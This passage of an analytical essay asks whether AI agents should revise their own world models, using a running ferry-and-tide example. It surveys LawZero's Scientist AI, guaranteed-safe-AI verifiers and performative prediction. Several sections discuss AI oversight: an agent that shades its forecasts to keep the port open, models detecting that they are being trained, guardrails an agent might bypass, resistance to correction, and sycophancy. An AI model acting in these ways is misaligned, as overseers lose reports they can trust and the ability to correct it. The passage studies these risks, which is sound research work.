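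1. The agent can add the tide to its model (A) or go on calculating as before, while knowing that tides exist (B). Both are actions open to it.
2. To justify A by its consequences, the agent has to compare A with B, and it can do this only within some model.
3. In a model that includes the tide, A may well come out ahead, since a gauge could add up to 0.4 per slot. But an agent that reasons with this model has already chosen A.
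4. In the tideless model, the tide affects nothing, so adding it makes no difference to the result.
5. A higher-level model that compares the two must itself either count the tide as relevant or leave it out. The same problem returns there, and at every level above.

Van Hoek nevertheless thinks that the agent should prefer A, because once it has judged the tide to be a relevant part of reality, knowingly keeping a model without the tide is a defect that it can recognise without a forecast. In a footnote, van Hoek responds to the suspicion that "relevant" already means "worth including for its consequences". An agent can know that the tide bears on lateness, van Hoek writes, without knowing which action that fact favours.

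Van Hoek's argument may not answer DiGiovanni. DiGiovanni's P1 applies only to preferences whose reason is an impartial comparison of consequences. By van Hoek's own account, the preference for A has a different reason, so one can accept both P1 and the preference. A commenter also noted that P1 appeals to an idealised self who knows everything relevant. Van Hoek answered that positing such a self assumes the problem away, because that self has no revising left to do. This is a fair objection to using the idealised self as a guide to learning, but P1 only requires the agent to have grounds for expecting its better-informed self to approve, and the ferry agent could have those grounds without being that self. Van Hoek also conceded to the same commenter that defeating P1 would leave DiGiovanni's conclusion unproved, not false.

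### "Defective to what end?"

The argument matters here because it would apply to any agent that chooses by expected value, altruistic or not. One commenter asked, "Defective to what end?" and suggested that if leaving out the new finding has better consequences, perhaps the agent should leave it out.

Van Hoek replied that the old model is defective as a model of reality, but granted that keeping it might serve some particular goal better. This concession weakens the argument considerably. Every model omits almost everything, and omitting the gulls on the quay does not make the ferry agent's model worse. The tide is different because it affects crossings, which matter for the agent's objective. A norm against leaving out *relevant* facts therefore needs an account of relevance, and the easiest account is usefulness. Van Hoek instead proposes relevance to the domain that the agent is trying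 to model, but someone still has to choose that domain.

There is a more direct way to resist the regress, which is to deny that the agent has just two models to reason with. Suppose a passenger tells the ferry agent about tides and mentions the gauge on the quay. The agent gives 1% probability to the possibility that using the gauge would gain it 0.4 per slot, and otherwise expects no gain. Rebuilding its model would cost it 3, the reward for three punctual crossings. Over the next 1,000 slots, the expected gain from rebuilding is

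$$0.01 \times 0.4 \times 1000 - 3 = +1$$

so the agent should rebuild. In this calculation, the agent neither relies on the tide nor ignores it, but treats it as something that might matter. It could hardly do otherwise, because an agent with no representation of the tide could not even describe the choice between A and B. An engineer who decides whether to include air resistance in a calculation is in the same position. The engineer knows about air resistance either way, and asks whether the more complicated model is worth the trouble.

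The regress therefore fails for an idea that the agent already has. The discovery enlarged what the agent can represent, and the agent now has only to choose which tool to use for its forecasts. Van Hoek is right that no calculation inside the old model could have produced the discovery, but this repeats Deutsch's point about how an agent gets new ideas.

### Searching for an unknown omission

Most of a real agent's trouble comes earlier, when there is no passenger and it has no X to consider. Another comment raised this problem, noting that there are countless other X's nobody has found. Van Hoek answered that the norm forbids an agent to shut out relevant information merely because it would disrupt the agent's model, but does not require the agent to find every X. Under this version, a ferry agent whose model omits the tide complies with the norm if it never encounters a sign of one, though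 it still loses up to 0.4 per slot.

In further comments, van Hoek proposed a more demanding view that distinguishes two kinds of rationality. Predictive rationality means choosing the action with the best expected consequences, given the agent's model. Corrective rationality means choosing what keeps the agent able to discover and correct its errors, given that the model may be wrong. An agent can find mistakes in its model, but it cannot guarantee on its own that its way of checking would reveal all of them. Van Hoek's remedy is contact with other models, which are also flawed but usually in different places. The example is the story of the blind men who each touch a different part of an elephant and form a false theory of it. They can improve on all of their theories by noticing that their reports conflict.

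Van Hoek's professional example is the eradication of measles, which takes surveillance, models, vaccination, and repeated changes of strategy as assumptions turn out to be wrong. The example illustrates corrective rationality well, but a health agency can also justify surveillance in the ordinary way, by the cases it expects to prevent. Showing that correction needs a separate justification would require a case in which nobody can estimate the benefit of correction.

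The ferry agent may be in such a case. Suppose it could give up 3 units of reward to run an open-ended search for something missing from its model. Over 1,000 slots, the search is worthwhile if the agent expects it to raise the average reward by more than 0.003 per slot. If the agent expects an improvement of 0.01 per slot, the search has a net value of +7. If it expects 0.001, the net value is −2. With no idea of what it might find, the agent may have no reason to pick one estimate over the other.

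DiGiovanni reports that Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill deny this is a special difficulty, since an agent always lacks some information about what will happen and can still make trade-offs. DiGiovanni answers that under ordinary uncertainty an agent can at least specify the outcomes it is trading off, whereas here any exact value for the leftover "catch-all" possibility would be arbitrary. But DiGiovanni acknowledges that people can trust rough judgements where they understand the mechanisms well and have a record of success in similar situations. An operator with twenty years of harbour logs, for example, could count how often earlier models missed something important and base the value on that, but an agent in unfamiliar surroundings has no such record.

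Van Hoek's case survives only as a rule for surroundings where every estimate of the value of searching is arbitrary. Expected value then favours neither searching nor stopping, so a standing commitment to look for errors can decide between them without contradicting any calculation. The agent might never derive this commitment for itself, but a designer who has watched many models fail can estimate its value and build it in for reasons that a supporter of the performance standard would accept.

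### Whether good beliefs are only a means

A designer who reasons that way is still treating good beliefs as a means to good results. In *Epistemic Rationality as Instrumental Rationality*, the philosopher Thomas Kelly (2003) argued that epistemic rationality, the kind that concerns what to believe, cannot be a special case of choosing means to ends. Someone who plans to see a film may much prefer not to know how it ends. If a friend blurts out the ending, that person has a strong reason to believe it, although believing it serves none of their goals and spoils one of them. Similarly, someone who doesn't care whether Bertrand Russell was left-handed still has reason to believe he was if they come across good evidence for it. A person who gives up a goal no longer has that goal as a reason to take the means to it, but they still have reason to believe what the evidence supports.

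A parallel case is the ferry whose late crossings carry no penalty, so that a gauge is worth nothing to the agent. Suppose the agent reads the gauge anyway, sees that the tide is strong and keeps believing it is weak. It loses no reward, but on Kelly's view it has still made a mistake.

Adam Leite (2007), in *Epistemic Instrumentalism and Reasons for Belief*, replied that Kelly conflates what the evidence supports with what a person ought to believe. The reading supports a strong tide for every agent, whatever its goals, because that support depends only on facts about gauges and water. But whether a particular agent ought to form the belief may depend on its goals. A supporter of the performance standard can therefore accept that Kelly's examples show support to be independent of purpose, and still deny that the ferry agent has failed to do anything it should have done.

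Even if Kelly is right, his argument is not enough to support the understanding standard, because it concerns only what to believe on evidence an agent already has. Reading a gauge, running an experiment or spending a week looking for a new concept are actions that take time or resources, and ordinary practical reasons apply to them. Kelly's argument counts against ignoring a gauge reading, but an agent could believe exactly what its evidence supports and still never look for more evidence or think to build a gauge.

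### What a predictive model can leave out

If designers did want an agent to aim at understanding, they would need some idea of what that is beyond accurate prediction. In *Beyond World Models*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) work from cases rather than define understanding. They take a world model to be an internal representation that tracks objects, their states and the rules by which those states change. They claim that having such a model does not amount to understanding, but not that AI systems cannot understand.

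Their first case is a computer made of dominoes, a thought experiment by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Each domino stands up again shortly after it falls, so signals can run through the network repeatedly. To find out whether 641 is prime, an operator places 641 dominoes in an input row and tips the first. Dominoes fall along one track if the network finds a divisor and along another if it finds none. Suppose someone asks why a certain domino on the divisor track never fell. In a model that follows every domino, the answer is that the neighbouring dominoes never fell either, and the same answer applies to those neighbours. A much better explanation is that 641 is prime.

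Gupta and Pruthi find a similar gap in mathematics. The mathematician Henri Poincaré observed that most people who have checked every step of a proof still want to know why the steps come in that order. One of Gupta and Pruthi's examples is Don Zagier's one-sentence proof that every prime that leaves remainder 1 on division by 4 is a sum of two squares. For such a prime *p*, the proof considers all the triples of positive whole numbers that satisfy

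$$x^2 + 4yz = p$$

For *p* = 13, the three triples are (1, 1, 3), (1, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 1). A clever rule pairs off the triples and always leaves exactly one without a partner, so their number is odd. Swapping *y* and *z* also pairs them, and because their number is odd, it must leave some triple without a partner. In that triple *y* = *z*, so *p* = *x*² + (2*y*)². Here the triple is (3, 1, 1), which gives 13 = 3² + 2². A reader can verify each step without knowing why anyone would think of those triples or which step is crucial. Gupta and Pruthi argue that a model of the proof as a chain of valid steps would leave out the same things.

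The case closest to model revision is Niels Bohr's theory of the atom, in which electrons keep to fixed orbits and jump between them. Someone can picture the orbits and predict the jumps without knowing that Bohr proposed them to explain why atoms emit light only at certain sharp frequencies. Popper held that such a person does not understand the theory as the solution to a problem, and Gupta and Pruthi agree.

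The difference could matter to the ferry agent. An agent that inherited a tide variable from its designers might predict lateness as well as one that worked out the tide for itself. But suppose engineers build a barrage across the harbour mouth and the forecasts start to fail. An agent that knows the tide was added to the model to explain why crossings in similar-looking slots differed also knows what a replacement theory has to explain.

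One objection is that a world model could include the missing ideas, with "641 is prime" as one of its states. Gupta and Pruthi answer that this makes the thesis about world models irrefutable, because one can describe any success at understanding as a richer set of states. Their answer works against people who equate understanding with having a world model, but it gives much less support to the claim that understanding must be a goal. A system with limited memory that had to forecast the last domino for thousands of different inputs would need much less computation if it tested for primality instead of simulating the dominoes. The need to predict efficiently might therefore lead it to the abstract idea, even if understanding were not one of its goals.

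### What such an agent would contain

Liu and van der Schaar (2025) make the most detailed proposal for building an agent that directs its own learning, in *Position: Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning*. Metacognition is thinking about one's own thinking. In their framework, it has three components: knowledge of the agent's abilities, its tasks and the available ways to learn; planning what to learn next and how; and evaluation of whether the learning worked, which informs later plans. They call metacognition extrinsic when designers fix these functions in advance, and intrinsic when the agent performs them itself.

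The argument for the intrinsic kind is that a fixed learning procedure may stop working well when the domain or the agent changes. For example, training a model on its own correct answers may work in mathematics but fail in fine motor control. And if an agent's ability to produce solutions outgrows its ability to check them, a learning loop that relies on self-checking becomes less effective.

Liu and van der Schaar compare three systems from 2022 and 2023. STaR, a language model that trains on its own chains of reasoning that led to right answers, makes almost none of these decisions for itself. Voyager, which plays the game Minecraft, keeps a library of skills it has written as code and chooses its next task based on what it can already do. It learned more successfully than versions that followed fixed guidance, including a curriculum by human experts, but it never changes how it learns.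 Generative Agents are characters in a simulated town who periodically draw general conclusions from their experiences and plan differently afterwards. Liu and van der Schaar consider this evidence preliminary and call for systematic comparisons. They found few systems, if any, that revise how they learn.

Even an agent with all three components could miss the tide, depending on how it evaluates itself. If the tideless ferry agent checks only whether its forecasts are right on average, it will find nothing to improve. It could instead score each forecast by the squared difference between the probability it gave to lateness and the outcome, counting a late crossing as 1 and a punctual one as 0. A constant forecast of 50% would then have an average error of 0.25. An agent that could tell strong tides from weak ones would forecast 90% or 10%, with an average error of 0.09. An agent built to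 reduce this error has a reason to look for whatever separates late crossings from punctual ones, even before it sees how the answer would earn it anything. Reducing this error is a version of the understanding standard that an engineer could use, though a drive to do so brings its own dangers.

Liu and van der Schaar argue for metacognition because they expect it to improve long-run performance, not because they value understanding in itself. They also don't want agents to have complete control of their own improvement, because such an agent might get stuck in unproductive loops or drift away from human values. But an agent that needs people to supervise every step can improve only as fast as those people can work. In one of their compromises, people set the main objectives and limits, and the agent manages its learning within them. This is consistent with Deutsch's claim about models but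 not with his claim about goals. In another, people hand over control gradually as the agent becomes more capable, trustworthy and transparent, and at some point they would have to decide whether to hand over control of its objectives too.

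## The view that modelling and acting should be kept apart

An agent that revises its own theory of the world also uses that theory to pursue its goals, which can distort what it reports. Suppose late crossings carry no penalty, so the ferry agent gains by sailing in any tide, and the harbourmaster closes the port whenever the agent forecasts more than a 50% chance of lateness. In a strong tide the true chance is 90%, but a crossing still earns the agent 0.1 on average. An agent that understands both the tide and the harbourmaster will therefore forecast 50%. A separate forecaster trained only to reduce its squared error has an incentive to forecast 90%, because forecasting 50% would raise its average squared error in strong tides from 0.09 to 0.25.

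A better theory can thus make the agent's forecasts less trustworthy, because the agent learns which forecasts keep the port open. The same theory makes the separate forecaster more accurate. The strongest reason for separating modelling from acting is that designers can encourage a system to improve its theories without limit if it has nothing to gain from any particular answer.

### The Scientist AI

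*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that an agent is dangerous only if it has intelligence, ways to act on the world, and goals. The paper proposes a "Scientist AI" that would be highly intelligent but have no goals, and whose only action would be to give probabilities. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, founded the non-profit LawZero in 2025 to build such a system. The paper counts a system as goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. By this definition, a classifier trained in the standard way on its observations has no goal, but it would have one if its designers arbitrarily doubled the weight on one class.

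The 2025 design has two components. A world model generates theories, written as statements about causes and effects, and gives each a probability that depends on how well it fits the data and how short it is. Each extra bit needed to write a theory down halves its prior probability. An inference machine then answers questions by averaging over the theories:

$$P(Y \mid X, D) = \sum_T P(T \mid D)\,P(Y \mid X, T)$$

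Here *D* is the data, *T* a theory, *X* the question with its context and *Y* a possible answer. Suppose the harbour's red flag has always flown in strong tides and never in weak ones, and the theories "flags delay boats" and "tides delay boats" are equally probable. For a crossing in a strong tide with the flag down, the flag theory gives a 10% chance of lateness and the tide theory 90%. The Scientist AI would answer 50%. A system that had settled on the flag theory would answer 10% without indicating any doubt.

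In practice there are far too many theories to add up, so neural networks would approximate both components. Bengio and colleagues think the division would reduce the data needed, because a description of how the world works is often much shorter than a method for answering questions about it. The rules of Go fit on a page, but playing Go well takes a large network, which can train on games generated from the rules. Similarly, the inference machine could train on examples that the world model generates.

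*The Scientist AI*, LawZero's non-technical overview (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), describes a generator that proposes hypotheses and arguments and an estimator that gives their probabilities. It requires the estimator to be neutral but relaxes this requirement for the generator, which may produce misleading or even self-serving arguments, because the estimator checks them. This resembles the conjecture and criticism that Deutsch describes, except that here separate components do the two jobs.

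The overview also explains how LawZero would keep human goals out of the training data. A page that says the Earth is flat becomes a record that its source made that claim. The record is true even though the claim is false, and the system has to use its other information to infer whether the claim is true. Many such pages would provide evidence about the people who write them, but need not change the system's estimate of whether the Earth is flat.

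### Why the predictor should have no goals

A randomly initialised network has no coherent goals, and neither does the ideal predictor that training aims at, but the network might acquire some during training. LawZero's main protection against this is to train on a fixed set of data and never reward a prediction for what happens after someone uses it. Fornasiere and colleagues call this consequence invariance. Developers may add later observations to the data for a new training run, but they may not choose between versions of the predictor based on what happened when people used them.

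The 2025 paper gives further reasons. Each well-posed question has exactly one correct probability, so the system cannot choose an answer for its effects. The system also keeps no memory between questions, so it cannot store a plan. Finally, a theory with a hidden agenda is longer than the same theory without one, and ten extra bits make it 1,024 times less probable before any data is considered.

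Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, turn part of this argument into a theorem. They add a guardrail, which withholds any answer that the predictor itself expects to raise the risk of a specified harm by too much. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would still raise that risk beyond a set limit, compared with never answering. The theorem states that

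$$\nu_t\{Q : Q \text{ is dangerous}\} \;\le\; C_{\text{bad}}\,R_{\text{shell}}$$

where *Q* is a predictor and ν*ₜ* gives the probability of each predictor that training might have produced by step *t*. The proof sorts predictors into bands according to how far their answers are from the ideal ones. *R*<sub>shell</sub> is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and *C*<sub>bad</sub> is the most by which training can multiply the share in a band. If the share were one in a trillion and training could multiply it by a thousand, the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a billion.

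The proof takes a few lines, and its conclusion depends on whether both numbers are small. Nobody can compute either number directly. The paper argues that serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes. In its example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot has to misjudge 100 conversational turns for each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors made any one of these errors, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10<sup>−20,000</sup>.

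But one mistaken belief, such as the belief that gradual manipulation is harmless, could cause all 10,000 errors. The share would then be closer to 1%. Bengio and colleagues say that the theorem does not assume independence, and that broad errors tend to move a predictor into a different band. This only partly answers the objection, because *R*<sub>shell</sub> is the share in the worst band, whichever band that is.

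The theorem also concerns hidden goals, not ignorance. By its standard, a predictor is honest if it draws the best conclusion from the available data, and that conclusion may be wrong. If the harbour's records contain no trace of the tide, an honest predictor will give every crossing a 50% chance of lateness, and the guardrail will use that figure. The paper assumes that the hypothesis class contains a correct model of the world, and defends this by allowing models to be programs of any length. This rules out misspecification in principle, but the generator may never propose the correct model in practice, as Deutsch's objection to exhaustive search implies.

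### What LawZero has built and tested

Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that the Scientist AI was still under construction in November 2026 and that LawZero started with $40 million from philanthropists. The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) reports CAN$300 million in funding from the Canadian and German governments. LawZero (2026) announced in July that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating the main components at scale.

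The published case for the design is still theoretical. The 2026 safety paper lists requirements for the step that attributes claims to their sources, but it gives no finished algorithm for that step and leaves testing to future work. The 2025 paper cites earlier systems that learned to sample causal theories in roughly the right proportions, but those systems worked in narrow domains with short theories.

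In an experiment described on LawZero's *Research* page, researchers disturbed a language model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. Models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could often identify the sentence with perfect accuracy. Developers sometimes use one of these types of disturbance in training, so a model might be able to detect that it is being trained. The result supports LawZero's worries about present systems but does not test its proposed alternative.

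### World models that people audit

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues including Bengio and Omohundro, separates modelling from acting differently. In its plan, the agent may be a system that nobody understands, but it operates alongside three other parts. A world model describes what the agent's actions would cause, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the agent meets the specification according to the model, or puts a bound on the chance that it does not.

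The paper ranks world models by how much safety they would provide. At Level 1, the model is a trained simulator that nobody can inspect. At Level 2, a machine learns causal models, and people test whether it gives enough credence to theories that scientists have proposed. At Level 3, human experts fully audit the causal models. At Level 4, the models are formally verified simplifications of the laws of physics. At Level 5, there is no model, because the specification has to hold in every possible world.

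Who can change the model also depends on the level. One Level 2 method allows training to continue while the system runs, so the model could change without a person approving each change. At Level 3, a machine may help write a new version, but experts would have to audit that version before the guarantee covered it.

A proof of this kind is no more reliable than the model. Suppose the specification forbids any crossing with more than a 60% chance of being late. In the tideless model every crossing has a 50% chance, so the verifier approves them all. In reality half of them have a 90% chance. The proof contains no mistake, so a better verifier would not help.

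Dalrymple and colleagues include uncertainty about the model in the guarantee, in response to the objection that the world is too complex to model. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for *n* steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)<sup>*n*</sup>. After 1,000 steps, this bound is 37% if ε is one in a thousand and 99.9% if ε is one in a million. But someone has to estimate ε, and an engineer who overlooks a factor such as the tides will set it too low.

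They also reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a persuasive reason to write the model down. They further argue that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably would show that accurate models are possible. This argument is weaker, because people might not be able to audit the AI's model. They themselves doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both accurate and easy to understand, so they propose listing everything a person might do and requiring the agent to be safe in every case. This could rule out many useful actions.

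LawZero now continues Bengio's research, one of several agendas that the 2024 paper grouped together. LawZero's guardrail also checks proposed actions against a model of the world, but it relies on estimated probabilities, whereas the most ambitious versions of the 2024 plan would require a proof.

### Errors that leave no sign

Both plans leave part of the correction to people, because any system's model of the world can be wrong without showing any sign of it. Bengio and colleagues compare the search for theories to a visually impaired person trying to find all the world's mountains with only an altimeter. Each reading gives the height of one spot, and no number of readings proves that there isn't a higher peak elsewhere. The ferry agent whose model leaves out tides has the same problem, although any sailor could tell it what is missing.

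Bengio and his co-authors therefore want the system to consider every theory that human scientists have proposed. That would keep it from overlooking the tide, but it could still miss something nobody has thought of. A system that learns mainly from human writing may also miss the same things as its auditors. Human correction is most useful where people's errors differ from the machine's, which is also why van Hoek recommends contact with other flawed models.

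Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, gives a similar reason for asking them to put human oversight first during the present phase of AI development: current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. Claude models often work as agents, so this case for human correction does not depend on separating modelling from acting. It concerns who makes the final decision, and an agent with goals could also accept correction. Proponents of separation add that a system with goals may have a reason to resist correction.

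### Predictions that change what they predict

Even a system that only makes predictions affects the world if people act on its predictions. Researchers call this performative prediction. Suppose the port publishes a forecast each morning of the percentage of crossings that will run late. If the forecast is above 50%, the dockhands see no point in staying and go home, and 95% of crossings run late. Otherwise they stay, and 30% run late. The port could therefore publish either 95% or 30%, and its forecast would be accurate.

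A system rewarded for accuracy measured after the event would learn to publish a forecast of 95% rather than 30%, because its average squared error would be 0.0475 instead of 0.21. This would make nearly every ferry late, although nobody had given the system a goal concerning ferries. Bengio and colleagues reject long-run accuracy as an objective because a system can achieve it by making the world more predictable.

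One of their remedies is to ask what would happen if nobody saw the answer. The forecast then cannot influence itself, but it describes a harbour where nobody reads forecasts. The 2026 design instead asks what would happen if the port published each possible forecast, and looks for one that would remain true:

$$q = Q\big(y \mid x,\ \mathrm{do}(\text{publish } q)\big)$$

The term "do" means that the system treats publication as an outside intervention, which can change the future but provides no evidence about the past. In this harbour the equation has two solutions, 95% and 30%, but such an equation can also have no solution. This would happen if the harbourmaster sent extra crew whenever the forecast was above 50%, and 10% of crossings ran late with the extra crew and 90% without it. Every forecast would then be wrong. The paper's fallback is to publish the forecast closest to being consistent,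 which in this second case is 50%, 40 percentage points too low.

When several forecasts are consistent, the system needs a rule for choosing one. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest a rule that ignores consequences, such as picking the least confident forecast. Bengio and colleagues would also allow a preference for the forecast with the lower predicted risk of harm, provided that people can audit the rule. In the example, both rules select 30%. If the consistent forecasts were 2% and 60%, the first rule would select 60% and delay far more ferries. Choosing a rule is therefore a decision about the harbour, even if the rule ignores consequences. The advantage of separation is that this decision is written in code that people can read rather than hidden in the predictor.

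That advantage depends on the predictor answering the "what if" questions accurately, which Fornasiere and colleagues call an open problem. The mathematical condition meant to keep the predictor neutral also has gaps. In an example from the 2026 safety paper, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and the published forecast sets the odds of each move. The condition prevents the predictor from steering the number towards +5 from both sides, because any pull towards +5 must be matched by an equal pull towards −5. But it allows steering towards zero, because zero is its own mirror image.

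### Who chooses the experiments

Some errors can be found only by acting. The harbour's logs, for example, do not show whether the flag theory or the tide theory is right. To test them, someone has to take the flag down during a strong tide and let a ferry sail. If that crossing is late, the probability of the tide theory rises from 50% to 90%.

In the 2025 proposal, the Scientist AI suggests experiments and people carry them out. A generator favours experiments with the largest expected drop in uncertainty about which theory is true. Lowering the flag in a strong tide has an expected drop of about 0.53 bits. Sailing with no flag in a weak tide has an expected drop of zero, since both theories predict the same result. A second check would screen out harmful or unethical experiments.

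A critic can object that choosing an experiment is already a form of action. A system that ranks experiments by how much they would reveal prefers some futures to others, so it resembles a knowledge-seeking agent, whose objective is to gain information. The 2025 paper recognises part of this risk. It warns that such a system might tamper with its sources of information, and would bar the system from proposing experiments that involve tampering.

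The 2026 overview goes further, saying that the Scientist AI performs no experiments and has no drive to settle uncertainty. If two theories fit the past equally well, it averages over them. This answers the objection, but the system would go on giving 50% indefinitely unless people decided to lower the flag. It might report that its theories make different predictions, but people would have to notice that the difference matters and be willing to run a test. An agent that had to sail anyway might come across the answer sooner.

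### Agents built around a predictor

A person could also turn the predictor into part of an agent, even if all its answers were honest. Bengio and colleagues describe a program that repeatedly queries the predictor about what an agent with a certain goal would do next, carries out the predicted action, and includes the result in the next query. The predictor supplies the intelligence, and the program supplies the goal, the memory and the means to act.

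LawZero would respond by restricting access. Fornasiere and colleagues would let users ask only factual questions and bar them from asking how agents behave, while another copy of the system screened out harmful requests. These limits work only on copies that stay under the developer's control. The 2025 paper concedes that technical measures are not enough and calls for laws and treaties as well. The 2026 theorem covers only the predictor, and the safety of agents built on it remains future work.

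Separation could still make such an agent safer. In the ferry example, the harbourmaster could consult a forecaster that gains nothing from keeping the port open, even if the system steering the boat does. LawZero intends its guardrail to work this way with other companies' agents. But the guardrail helps only if the agent cannot bypass it, and Bengio and colleagues say it must be at least as capable as the agent it guards.

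### What separation might cost

That requirement could be expensive, since a developer would need a second system as capable as the first. Separation may also make the model less useful. Grimm and colleagues showed that an agent with limited capacity can do better by modelling only what affects its decisions. A predictor with no goals in a harbour has no basis of its own for modelling the tide rather than the number of gulls on the quay.

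The designers can supply that priority through the questions they train the predictor to answer. This lets them decide which parts of the world matter without giving the predictor a preference about what happens there. The 2026 safety argument requires training to give real weight to questions about harm. But the designers can overlook the water, as the ferry agent did, and if nobody asks about it, the predictor may use its capacity to model other things.

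Bengio and colleagues argue that attributing claims to sources removes no information, so their predictor could in principle do whatever a language model's text prediction does, but they say they have not tested this. The full design would not start from an existing language model, which might already have absorbed human goals, so LawZero would have to recover such a model's abilities through new training. The 2025 paper acknowledges that systems with explicit world models have excelled mainly in games and simulations, where the rules are known in advance, and have generally done less well where they had to learn the rules.

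## Does pursuing a goal expose a wrong model?

People who hold the three views disagree first about whether an agent pursuing its goal will discover the errors in its model. Good's theorem doesn't settle this, because an agent whose model leaves out tides sees no value in a tide gauge. But the agent might still discover its error by accident if everyday experience kept contradicting its forecasts. Statisticians and economists have worked out conditions under which this happens and others under which it doesn't.

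### The least wrong hypothesis

A learner whose list of hypotheses lacks the truth still learns something. As data accumulate, it concentrates its belief on whichever hypothesis comes closest to the truth. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved this for a learner that watches data it cannot influence. "Closest" refers to relative entropy, also known as Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a yes-or-no event such as a late crossing, it is

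$$D(p \,\|\, q) = p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

where *p* is the true chance of lateness and *q* the chance under the hypothesis. It is zero if the two agree. Otherwise it gives, in units called nats, how much worse the hypothesis predicts an average crossing than the truth does.

Suppose the ferry agent considers only two lateness rates, 30% and 60%, when the true rate is 50%. The divergence is 0.087 nats for 30% and 0.020 for 60%. Each late crossing doubles the odds in favour of 60%, and each on-time crossing multiplies them by 4/7. An agent that starts with even odds and sees 50 late crossings in 100 will end with odds of about 800 to 1 in favour of 60%. It becomes nearly certain of a false hypothesis, and further data increase its certainty.

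Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended the result to models with infinitely many parameters, under some conditions on the prior. However, Berk showed with an example that the learner may never settle if several hypotheses are equally close to the truth. A ferry agent that considered only 40% and 60% would have this problem. Each late crossing would multiply the odds it gives 60% by 1.5 and each punctual one would divide them by 1.5, so it would drift for ever between being nearly certain of one rate and nearly certain of the other.

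### When the agent chooses what it sees

Berk's learner only watches, but an agent's actions also decide what there is to watch. Suppose the agent that considers 30% and 60% starts with even odds and is short-sighted, meaning that it takes whichever action looks best for the present slot. Sailing is worth +0.4 if the rate is 30% and −0.2 if it is 60%. With weight *w* on 60%, the agent expects to earn

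$$0.4(1-w) - 0.2w = 0.4 - 0.6w$$

from sailing. It therefore sails until *w* passes two thirds, which means odds of 2 to 1, and then stays in port.

The agent's odds eventually pass 2 to 1 because their logarithm rises by an average of 0.067 per crossing, the difference between the two divergences. The logarithm has to rise by 0.69 to pass that threshold, and it can overshoot by at most another 0.69 because a late crossing only doubles the odds. Dividing the total rise by 0.067 gives an average of 10 to 21 crossings. A few long runs raise this average, and half the time the agent has stopped by its third crossing.

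After that, the agent has no crossings to learn from, so its weight on 60% stays where it was, between 67% and 80%. Blind sailing was worth zero on average, so the agent loses nothing by giving it up. But it never earns the 0.4 per slot that knowing the tide would bring, and it no longer produces the late and punctual crossings that might have suggested a tide.

Patience only delays this, because although a patient agent would accept some losses for the chance of learning that the rate is 30%, any agent that discounts the future gives up at some weight below 100%. If that weight were 95%, it would stop after 44 to 55 crossings on average.

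Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, gave a general account of where such agents come to rest. Let σ(*a*) be how often the agent takes action *a*, *Q*\*(· | *a*) the true odds of what follows, and *Q*<sub>θ</sub>(· | *a*) the odds under hypothesis θ. The hypotheses that best fit the agent's experience are

$$\Theta^*(\sigma) = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_a \sigma(a)\, D\big(Q^*(\cdot \mid a) \,\|\, Q_\theta(\cdot \mid a)\big)$$

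In a Berk-Nash equilibrium, the agent believes only in hypotheses from this best-fitting set and acts optimally given that belief. The fit depends on σ, so the agent's behaviour partly determines which hypothesis fits best.

Sailing in every slot is not an equilibrium for the ferry agent, because the best-fitting rate is then 60%, and sailing loses money at that rate. Staying in port is an equilibrium because, with no crossings to observe, both rates fit equally well, and the agent may give 60% enough weight to justify staying. Esponda and Pouzo proved that if such agents' behaviour settles, it settles in a Berk-Nash equilibrium.

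In another of their examples, the agent keeps acting and still goes wrong. An instructor praises or criticises each student after a first performance, then watches a second. The two performances are independent, so the comment has no effect. But the instructor doesn't account for regression to the mean, the tendency for unusual performances to be followed by more ordinary ones. Because the instructor praises good performances and criticises bad ones, students do worse after praise and better after criticism. The instructor concludes that criticism works and begins to criticise students who did well, even though this somewhat harms the instructor's reputation. If scores have a standard deviation of 1 and the reputational penalty for a dishonest comment is twice the score's distance from the average, the instructor ends up criticising about 81% of students.

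Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, applied the idea to language models. One of their cases is sycophancy, agreeing with users who are wrong. If a model cannot tell approval from accuracy, the approval it gets for agreeing supports the belief that agreeing was correct. In experiments on six model families, safe behaviour occurred only in narrow ranges of the reward settings, as their theory predicted. The experiments measured only behaviour, though, and a system could behave this way without holding the beliefs that the theory attributes to it.

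Xu and colleagues propose building models that cannot represent unsafe beliefs. This would stop a model from settling on those beliefs, but it shrinks the hypothesis class, so the designers could also exclude a true hypothesis by mistake.

### Truths that the agent never tests

A defender of the performance standard could blame these failures on the missing hypothesis, or on agents that put no value on information. Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026), in *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II*, removed both faults. Their agent repeatedly chooses a number *x* and observes

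$$y = \alpha + \beta x + \text{noise}$$

It starts with a prior that covers every possible α and β, updates by Bayes' rule, and fully accounts for what it would learn from each choice.

In one application, *x* is the size of an advertising campaign that costs *x*²/2, and *y* is sales, so the best campaign is *x* = β. Suppose α and β are both 10. A firm that believes α is 34 and β is 6 will choose *x* = 6 and expect sales of 34 + 36 = 70. Actual sales average 10 + 60 = 70, as the firm expects. It earns 70 − 18 = 52 per period, whereas a campaign of 10 would earn 60.

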